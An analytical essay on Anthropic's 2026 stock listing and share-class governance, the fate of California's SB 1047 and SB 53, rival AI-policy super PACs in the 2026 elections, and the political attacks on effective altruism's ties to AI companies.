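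The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued the company at $1.3 trillion at the close. The figure was $1.8 trillion including shares not yet issued, such as those Anthropic has promised its staff.

Buyers of these shares got very little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes five classes:

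| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and earlier investors | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| F | The founders, who share one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

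The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company called Founder LLC, where each has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can therefore decide how to cast the share's 50.1% of voting rights. The seven own about 10% of Anthropic in roughly equal parts, so four founders with around 6% of the company between them can outvote everyone who bought shares on the stock market. Issuing more shares would not reduce the founders' voting power, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

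Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests and business performance," as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It also asked investors not to see their purchase in "purely transactional terms," The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported. These warnings help Anthropic as well as investors, because shareholders who later object to a costly safety decision will find it hard to claim they weren't warned.

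Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose. Some may have, but demand was so strong that Anthropic priced the shares above its target range of $70 to $78, and about half of the institutions that applied got none. Investors may have believed in the mission or expected it to cost them very little. The second explanation would be awkward for Anthropic, because a safety commitment that never costs shareholders anything probably has little effect on how the company behaves.

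### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that could earn $10 billion in its first year. The board has seven members, four of whom the trust elected. Those four want another six months of safety tests, while the other three directors and all seven founders want to launch. (The numbers are invented.)

The four would win the vote. The founders' 50.1% counts only at shareholder meetings, and under Delaware law shareholders can't normally order a board to release a product. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have to accept the delay. If he launched the model anyway, the board could dismiss him. The trustees couldn't dismiss him themselves, because they can only choose directors.

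The founders could then try to change the board. Their special share lets them choose three directors, but only the trustees can remove the other four. If one of those four started to waver, the trustees could replace her, but they could not tell her how to vote, since a director has to use her own judgement on behalf of the company and its shareholders.

So the founders would have to overrule the trust, and they would need the employees' support to do it. Thezvi explains that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. That gives the most say to the staff who have pledged the most, a group that probably includes many people who worry about AI. They might side with the trust, but they also chose to work for these founders and might easily believe Dario Amodei if he told them the model was safe.

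Public shareholders who wanted the $10 billion could sue the four directors for neglecting their interests. They would probably lose, because the directors would have a safety reason for the delay, nothing to gain personally and a prospectus full of warnings. If the founders prevailed and launched the model, a shareholder who wanted more testing could sue the board instead, but the same forgiving standard would apply.

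The company and some groups of long-standing shareholders could also take the trustees to court to enforce the trust's terms, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who helped draft the arrangement. Members of the public have no such right, even though the trust exists for their benefit.

Formally, then, the four directors have a strong position unless the employees turn against them. But the founders could still threaten to resign and take much of the staff with them, and no charter can prevent that. A public fight would also cut the share price within minutes, and thousands of employees would see how much money the trust's caution was costing them.

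The disagreement could run the other way, with Amodei wanting to wait and the trust's directors wanting to launch. On the day of the listing he promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). That promise depends partly on directors he doesn't choose, who could outvote him and, in principle, dismiss him. In practice they would struggle to launch a model over the objections of the people who had built it.

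### Does this fix what went wrong at OpenAI?

As soon as OpenAI's board tried to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Unlike OpenAI's directors, Anthropic's must consider shareholders. The trustees are a step removed from the board and can influence the company but do not run it.

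Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that the company wanted stability but still thought a crisis like OpenAI's was possible there. Directors appointed by the trust will remember why it chose them, and they may one day have to choose between that purpose and the shareholders' interests.

Israel's argument is stronger on stability than on safety. Investors have less to fear from directors who must consider investors' financial interests, but those directors may find it harder to justify an expensive delay. The trust does correct one mistake at OpenAI, where the directors could not agree on replacements for those who left in 2023. At Anthropic, the trustees, who are outside the company, now have the right to fill most of the board seats.

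Anthropic is also better protected from its backers than OpenAI was. Google and Amazon hold shares with almost no votes, and nobody can take over the company by buying stock. The Irish Times estimated that the listing and the private sale left Anthropic with about $230 billion in cash, so no single investor can threaten to cut off its money. But Google and Amazon supply many of the computers Anthropic needs, so they could still have influence over it.

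The most important criticism now is that the founders' control may exceed the trust's power after the listing. In *What should I say publicly about accountability of frontier*, a business ethics professor raised this fear and wanted Anthropic to preserve the trust's power in full. The professor called the trust the best mechanism left for holding an AI company's leaders to their mission, but admitted that this was faint praise.

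The fear is partly justified. The trust kept its main power, the right to elect most of the board. But for as long as the founders' special share lasts, they have a majority on other shareholder votes, despite owning far less than half of the shares, and can overrule the trust with their employees' help. The founders also gained a smaller advantage from the trust's power. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq, where the shares trade, treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and doesn't require it to have a fully independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of the founders, on that committee.

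This makes the structure very good at protecting the founders from investors who would push for recklessness, but much less certain to protect the public from the founders. People who trust the founders may accept that, but the trust was meant to be independent mainly so that nobody would have to trust them.

The founders' special share will expire once most of them have left. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that an outsider could not replace all the directors at once. The trust would become the most powerful body at Anthropic, and its trustees, chosen by earlier trustees, would oversee managers who may never have met the founders. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic expects the singularity, when AI starts improving faster than people can follow, to come well before then.

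## Laws and elections: where movement advocates and companies joined or fought

Advocates connected with effective altruism have tried to get governments to regulate AI companies, first by paying for expert staff in Washington and later by sponsoring state bills. OpenAI opposed one of those bills, California's SB 1047, while Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after lawmakers softened it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Two years later, Anthropic was funding half the budget of a political group that wanted stricter rules, and OpenAI's president was a leading donor to the group opposing that group.

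### Fellows in Washington

In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a fellowship that placed people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks. A new nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, took over the programme. Politico's 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that more than a dozen AI fellows were at work. The three senators leading the majority leader's efforts on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted companies to need a licence to work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

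American law lets nonprofits pay the fellows' salaries, and other groups fund similar fellows. Critics objected to this programme because its funder cared about the laws the fellows might help write and had ties to companies those laws would cover. For example, Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser sat on its board. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest.

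Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not pursue particular policies, select fellows for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go to his philanthropic work.

These replies are fairly convincing about money but less so about beliefs. An August 2022 Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also said it valued ideological diversity. A fellow who already worries about AI-designed bioweapons could raise them with a senator without instructions from her funder.

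Congress had so few staff who understood AI that one fellow could plausibly affect what an office paid attention to, but the fellows had much less control over what became law. Several experts at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy also recommended licensing. One said he had shared a detailed plan with about 40 congressional staffers, but Congress did not adopt it.

### What SB 1047 would have required

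State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which means helping to develop it and campaigning for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The Action Fund was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022. The grant helped to build an organisation behind the bill, but it was not payment for the bill, which did not yet exist.

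The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It was concerned only with "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer of such a model would have had to:

1. Protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down, starting before training.
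2. Publish a safety plan and follow it.
3. Test the model before releasing it, and hold it back if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
4. Hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.
5. Report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their biggest customers were. Companies could not have retaliated against employees who reported dangers to the state, even if the company had broken no law. If a developer's violation caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the state could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fine would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones.

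### What Anthropic asked for

In July 2024, Anthropic told a legislative committee that it could not support an earlier, tougher version of the bill and sent a long list of proposed changes (Anthropic, 2024). It argued that AI safety was too new for a state agency to know which precautions worked. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a scaling policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic wanted the state to require a published safety plan, punish companies that lied about it, and otherwise wait. Under its proposal, a company whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused its model.

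Wiener amended the bill in August. He said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

| Anthropic's request | What the final bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Abolished it, but gave some of its duties to an existing agency |
| Limit penalties before any harm occurs | Allowed fines on developers only after harm or an imminent threat, but kept court orders |
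| Consider the quality of a company's safety plan when deciding whether it took reasonable care | Agreed |
| Remove the threat of perjury charges | Agreed |
| Remove rules requiring uniform prices for computing power and models | Agreed |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Made only small changes, for contractors |

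The amendments also lowered the general standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm to "reasonable care" to prevent it. But they made the bill stricter in some ways. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists new duties to publish safety plans and audit reports, as well as binding rules for auditors.

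The limit on early fines was probably the largest concession. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, even if it causes $200 billion of damage, so it would not be careful enough even if a penalty after the disaster were certain. An early fine for poor testing could help correct this. The attorney general could still have asked a court to stop the company, but would have had to discover the danger and persuade a judge in time.

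Anthropic's worry about bad rules was reasonable too, since an agency that required the wrong tests could have kept safety staff busy with paperwork. But companies can misjudge which dangers matter. The legislators listed cyberattacks as a critical harm in 2024, whereas Anthropic's scaling policy did not mention hacking when the company announced Mythos.

On 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Anthropic (2024) said the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this". It expected the remaining burdens to be manageable, and doubted that Congress would act soon enough to make a state law unnecessary. The letter was a useful but not very forceful endorsement for a governor under heavy pressure to veto the bill.

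### The opposition, the employees and the veto

OpenAI sent its own letter the same day, arguing that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, that differing state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers might leave California (OpenAI, 2024). It said it supported the aim of developing frontier AI safely, but proposed no amendments that would have won its support. Sam Altman had previously urged Congress to license AI companies. A company can consistently want a federal law and oppose a state one, but in practice OpenAI was rejecting the only serious rules on offer in favour of rules that Congress might never pass.

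Google and Meta also objected, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. More than 130 startup founders and the investor Y Combinator objected too, warning in a letter quoted by LAist that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech". Prominent researchers were divided. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it.

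The legislature passed it anyway, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. On 9 September, with the bill awaiting Newsom's decision, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter supporting it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their claim that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. The signatories included Jan Leike and Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah.

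Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories, of whom only 37 worked at the time for companies that opposed the bill (19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta). Those 37 took a risk, and their support was the most persuasive because they helped build these models and said their employers could manage the tests. But they did not threaten to stop work, and none of the three companies dropped its opposition.

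Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, according to a summary in Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*. It would cover a large model doing harmless work but not a small one in a dangerous setting. This objection is weaker against a bill about mass casualties than it would be against a law about all the ways AI can go wrong, such as a faulty system in a hospital. In 2024 the most expensive models were the most likely to have the abilities needed to cause mass casualties. Cost was still an imperfect guide, and would have become a worse one as cheaper models gained the same abilities.

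Outsiders can't tell how much the companies' lobbying influenced him. Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill, and some had urged him to veto it.

### Did the companies move, or did the bills?

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The state Senate had passed it by 37 votes to none before a July hearing, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it that month. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It has no yearly audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

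SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Each company decides what goes into its own plan, the state punishes dishonesty, and companies usually have 15 days to report an incident. The law is weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because it does not make a company with a poor safety plan share liability for a catastrophe. Anthropic had given qualified support to a tougher bill in 2024, so its stronger endorsement of SB 53 in 2025 does not show that it had come to accept tougher rules.

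In 2024, OpenAI argued that states should leave frontier models to the federal government. It later joined Anthropic in backing New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier models that legislators finalised in 2026, but only after they had rewritten the act to bring it much closer to California's SB 53. OpenAI already had to comply with SB 53, so a similar law in New York would require little extra work, and backing a mild law may also help to prevent a stricter one.

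The weaker laws still improve on voluntary promises, since a company that breaks its published framework now risks a fine. They also do more good than a stronger bill that a governor vetoes. To get them passed, the advocates gave up the parts of SB 1047 that would have let someone outside the company judge whether its precautions were good enough.

### Do safety rules protect the biggest companies?

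Critics of the movement's policy work often accuse it of aiding regulatory capture, in which companies get rules that serve their own interests. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing would entrench existing monopolies because only some companies could cope with it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would put costs on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but not on smaller ones.

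Who is right depends on the rule. If every company needs a licence before it can train an advanced model, a newcomer has to satisfy the government before it has anything to sell, while its established rivals already have lawyers and contacts in Washington. OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured licensing, but Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners", so even the companies with links to Open Philanthropy disagreed.

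| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost | Could it protect established companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing, 2023 | Anyone who wanted to build advanced AI | Yes, by keeping newcomers out |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers spending over $100 million on a model; large cloud providers | Somewhat, against a rival just reaching that size |
| SB 53, 2025 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Very little |

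SB 1047 would have cost most startups nothing directly, because they could not afford to train a covered model. A startup that adapted someone else's covered model would have had a developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on computing power to do so. The bill could more plausibly have put a company just above the threshold for covered models at a disadvantage to larger rivals. If tests and audits cost $10 million a year (an invented figure), they would add 10% to the budget of a company spending $100 million on training, but only 0.1% for one spending $10 billion. Startups could also have suffered indirectly if the legal risk had led a company such as Meta to stop releasing its models for free.

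The companies' behaviour also counts against the simplest version of the charge. OpenAI, Google and Meta would presumably have welcomed a law that protected them from competition, but all three opposed SB 1047. Anthropic, much smaller than Google or Meta, gave it qualified support. Companies can misjudge their interests, but it would be strange for all three to make the same serious mistake.

SB 53 is even harder to call a barrier to newcomers, because a new company with little revenue avoids its heaviest duties even if it has raised billions from investors. This is good for competition but rather bad for safety, since such a company could build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

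The evidence better supports the charge that the companies kept safety laws close to what they were already doing than the charge that they used those laws to shut out competitors. Anthropic openly asked for this in 2024 and had a respectable argument for it, but as a result the law requires little that a company with a scaling policy had not already promised.

### The 2026 elections

In August 2025 investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It raised $125 million that year. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), its largest donors included the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, as well as OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. The network wanted one federal framework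 in place of state AI laws, as did the Trump administration, some of whose officials were openly hostile to effective altruism.

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's advocacy group, Public First Action, which was half of the $80 million the group had raised (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) classes the $40 million as policy spending, not charity. Anthropic was paying to elect people who might regulate it, which is some evidence that it wants regulation. But a group that gets half its money from one company may find it hard to campaign for a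 law that company dislikes.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, who ran for Congress in a Manhattan Democratic primary in June 2026 and lost. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. OpenAI supported the RAISE Act, while its president, Greg Brockman, used his own money to help fund the campaign against Bores.

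One primary is too little evidence to tell whether the attacks decided the result, especially when the losing side spent nearly twice as much. The network may have cared as much about frightening other legislators. But the campaign also mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million. The letter on SB 1047 had not changed OpenAI's position, but the objection to the donation, like the demand to drop the exit agreements, was easy to satisfy.

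Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. They put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS. NDTV Profit counted November wins for 41 of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates, with two races still undecided, and for 10 of Public First's 17. These success rates are a poor measure of which network had more influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in close races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. The network spent more than $4 million on one of them, Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina.

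Public First can't claim much credit for those defeats. Democrats did well across the country, and two-thirds of voters said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats winning races in which they campaigned against data centres, an issue that has more to do with electricity bills than with human extinction. A politician elected on that issue may have no interest in testing models for dangerous abilities.

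Winning candidates don't always do what their backers want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads supporting Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Public First has a better chance of getting what it wants from two of its candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, because both will enter the House having already written AI laws, including Colorado's in Rutinel's case.

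Supporters of a federal safety law will still need 60 votes in the Senate to pass it, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. This makes it much easier to block a law than to pass one. But the federal framework that his donors want in place of the state laws would also need 60 votes, and the laws in California and New York remain until Congress passes such a framework.

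## What AI executives say about effective altruism, and the political attacks on it

Dario Amodei signed effective altruism's giving pledge in 2010, the year before the movement chose its name. He now says he is not an effective altruist. In September 2026 a political adviser to Donald Trump wrote a memo that circulated in the White House and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement. Because effective altruism has no membership list, examining a person's ties to it and what each tie is evidence of is more useful than asking whether they are an effective altruist.

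### Five kinds of tie

People at AI companies have had five main kinds of tie to effective altruism:

1. Some have called themselves effective altruists. Ben Mann, whom some lists count among Anthropic's founders, wrote a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist," according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*
2. Some have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, as Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown has.
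3. Some have worked for an EA organisation. Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic.
4. Some have taken money from the movement's donors. OpenAI accepted $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017.
5. Some have friends or relatives in the movement. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, used to be married to William MacAskill.

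Only Mann's post is a direct statement of belief, and it describes what he believed in 2019. Signing the pledge shows that a person was willing to promise a tenth of their income. A grant reflects the donor's judgment of the recipient, so taking one shows very little about what the recipient thought of the donor.

Between them, Anthropic's leaders have all five ties. Three of its seven founders (Dario Amodei, Brown and Jack Clark) have signed the pledge, according to Infobae. Askell has signed it too. The company's first two funding rounds came largely from donors connected with EA. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky.

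Dario Amodei's interest goes back to graduate school. Jared Kaplan, another founder, remembers sharing a car with him when both were doctoral students and discussing how to investigate which charitable causes "could do the most good," according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In 2010 Amodei wrote publicly about giving $10,000 to VillageReach, which works to improve access to vaccines. (His colleagues did not necessarily notice. Olivier Marre, who worked with him at Princeton, told AFP that he never saw someone on a strong moral quest.)

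It is less clear that EA gave Amodei his worries about AI. When he signed the Giving What We Can pledge, it was a promise to fight poverty in developing countries. The organization changed the wording only in 2014, to "improving the lives of others," which let people count donations for reducing the risks of technology. An anonymous witness quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* says the pivotal moment came when Amodei became interested in both AI and effective altruism, which "determined his trajectory." The witness may be right, but we can't tell from one unnamed person's memory how much of the influence came from the movement and how much from the technology.

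### What the Amodeis and Askell have said

In a 2023 remark to the New York Times, which CNN quotes, Amodei called himself "sympathetic" to the movement's ideas but objected to "dividing people up into tribes." Anthropic was still saying much the same in September 2026. The two views are consistent, since a person can agree with a movement's ideas without wanting to join it.

What Daniela Amodei and Askell told Wired in 2025 is harder to defend. Daniela Amodei said she was not the expert on effective altruism, didn't "identify with that terminology," and had the impression that the term was a bit outdated. Askell said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization."

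A critic on the EA Forum soon listed Anthropic's ties to effective altruism and called it dishonest to suggest that they were weak. He said the evasion made him trust Anthropic less to be honest when more was at stake, though he didn't mind whether the Amodeis called themselves effective altruists.

An Anthropic employee replied that he was an effective altruist and knew many colleagues who were. He thought the company had far more of the movement's character than almost any other large company, though far less than an EA organisation. He thought the quotations were misleading on their own, and also that it was very hard to look good in an interview with a journalist looking for hypocrisy. Another defender pointed out that the pledges were more than ten years old and that many early signers no longer had anything to do with the movement.

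Much of the argument was about Daniela Amodei's remark that she was not the expert. Some people thought it was unfair to expect her to be one because of her husband's career. Others replied that the couple's wedding website said in 2017 that they were both excited about effective altruism. That led to a side argument about whether it was fair to quote a wedding website against anyone, even the president of a frontier AI company.

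The critics had the better case. Daniela Amodei is entitled to say what she identifies with, and Askell's remark may be accurate about the company's daily work. But a reader who knew only these quotations would assume that Anthropic had a few effective altruists, as any big technology company does, and would not guess that all three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time had close ties to the movement.

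### Counting the signers

Infobae reports that the Wall Street Journal found at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees who had signed the pledge. The Financial Times found more than 60, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

Nearly 11,500 people worldwide have signed the pledge, or about one in 700,000. Counts made for the July 2026 letter on pacing AI suggest that Anthropic had around 5,000 employees at the time. Even if half of the 60 signatories have left the company, the rate among its staff is thousands of times the worldwide rate. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because most people have never heard of the pledge and many could not afford it. These figures also imply that about 99% of Anthropic's employees are not publicly known to have signed.

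Comparing AI companies with each other is fairer. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. (Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.) Three of the Anthropic employees were recruiters, who may have gone to hire people. Still, Anthropic has much closer links to the movement than its competitors do, unless their staff were unusually reluctant to register under their employer's name.

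### The other companies

Sam Altman has called EA an "incredibly flawed movement" that showed "very weird emergent behavior," according to a November 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. OpenAI had taken money from the movement and employed several people connected with it, so his criticism illustrates that accepting a grant is weak evidence of the recipient's beliefs.

Elon Musk is harder to place because his public support for caution about AI has come and gone. He warned about AI for years and called MacAskill's writings "a close match for my philosophy." The Standard reported that MacAskill put Sam Bankman-Fried in touch with him. But Musk's praise for MacAskill would have been a poor guide to what he did next. He started xAI, adding another competitor to the race that worries the movement, and in September 2026 he joined the executives calling for AI development to slow down.

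Google's two AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain, had different attitudes to effective altruism before they merged in 2023. Demis Hassabis had long hired people aligned with the movement at DeepMind. Google Brain employees told the Journal that they had largely ignored it and worked on practical uses of AI and its possible misuse. One former employee compared the merger to a forced marriage.

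There is little sign of effective altruism at Meta. Dustin Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook, but his donations are personal and are not evidence of the company's views.

### How the label became costly

The collapse of FTX in 2022 was the first blow to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried was the 1,888th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The organization later found that he had broken its community's rules and removed his name from its public list. His foundation had promised grants to many EA charities, and some never received the money they were counting on or had to give it back.

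For much of the public, the best-known effective altruist was now a convicted fraudster. He had worked alongside other effective altruists, some of whom took part in the fraud, and the movement's warnings about bias had not stopped them. His crimes don't refute the idea of comparing charities by their results, but they gave people reason to ask how effective altruists would behave if they held a great deal of power. Anyone running an AI company has to answer the same question, so the association was especially awkward for Anthropic.

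Weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman. Vinod Khosla, an OpenAI investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication." The evidence from the trial mostly points to a dispute about honesty, but Khosla's explanation spread quickly.

Some OpenAI employees also blamed the movement for the company's priorities, telling the Journal that research on controlling future superhuman AI was taking resources from work on immediate problems such as fraud and election misuse. OpenAI replied that it had invested heavily in moderating its products. The complaint looks odd now, because the team researching how to control superhuman AI reportedly never came close to getting the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

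The Trump administration's first complaints about Anthropic were mainly about party politics and regulation. In September 2025, TechRepublic reported on a Wall Street Journal profile in which David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, counted the company among the "AI doomers" who he said were slowing progress with rules. Sacks had also noticed that Anthropic had hired three Biden administration officials. Amodei, who had called Trump a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election, told the Journal that Anthropic's aims had nothing to do with being "woke" or opposing it.

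### The Pentagon dispute

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth summoned Amodei and gave him until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. If he refused, the Pentagon would cancel Anthropic's contract and treat the company as a danger to national security. Amodei insisted that Claude not be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

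Amodei refused, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used for companies linked to Russia and China. Trump called the company radical left. The same evening, Altman announced that OpenAI had signed the contract Amodei had turned down, according to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026). Some of the public took Anthropic's side. Within a day, Americans were uninstalling ChatGPT at three times the usual rate, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time.

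There is no public evidence that an EA funder, organisation or adviser influenced the refusal. Neither limit depends on the movement's ideas. Civil liberties groups have opposed mass surveillance for decades, and thousands of Google employees protested against military AI in 2018. Anthropic was also not acting on a general objection to war, since Claude had already been running on American military intelligence networks for about a year and a half through the data company Palantir.

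EA may have affected the decision more indirectly, by shaping Amodei's sense of what he owes to the public, but many other things in his life may have shaped that too. Officials and their allies sometimes use "effective altruist" as an insult for people who want to restrict AI, so the label explains little about why the two sides disagreed.

### From slogans to a White House memo

Attacks on the movement itself became much louder in September 2026, after Amodei published his essay calling for AI companies to slow down. Three days later, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior figures in the administration had made EA a target. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was also running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

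Yáñez-Richards (2026) reports in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* that official Defense Department accounts posted a slogan in favour of "Americanism" and against effective altruism. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism. But Sankar's boss, Alex Karp, has called Amodei "one of the great legends in tech and business."

The memo appeared the following week. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that the memo's author advises Trump on politics but does not work for the White House. The author wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families," and hypothetical future people over the living. The author also set out the Amodeis' ties, including Daniela Amodei's marriage, under the heading "The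 Anthropic knot." The memo covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds too, but did not directly link any of them to Dario Amodei.

Some of this is a hostile description of things effective altruists do believe. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, and many members give to animal charities. A donor who counts a foreigner's life equally isn't putting foreigners first, but will usually send money abroad because it goes further in poor countries. A nationalist can fairly object to that. The claim about Amodei is much weaker. He was an early signer who knew several of the founders, but others started the organisations and wrote the philosophy.

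The memo also gives no reason to think the warnings about AI are wrong. Whether a model can break into other companies' computers doesn't depend on its makers' views on shrimp welfare. By then, people in both parties had become concerned about AI safety, and people in both also disliked EA. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company and so had an interest in the matter, told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

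Within days of the memo targeting him, Amodei was a guest at a private White House dinner with Trump, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's man of the moment*. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting because, as one of them put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump. Amodei's critics tried again to undermine him hours before the dinner by giving Trump a hostile briefing on him, according to Curi (2026), in *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner*.

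### What a denial protects and what it hides

AI executives have practical reasons to reject the effective altruist label. Anthropic has to deal with an administration that treats effective altruists as opponents, and in September 2026 it was about to sell shares to investors who might worry about political trouble. It also has to hire thousands of people who have no interest in the movement. An executive who accepted the label would face repeated questions about Bankman-Fried.

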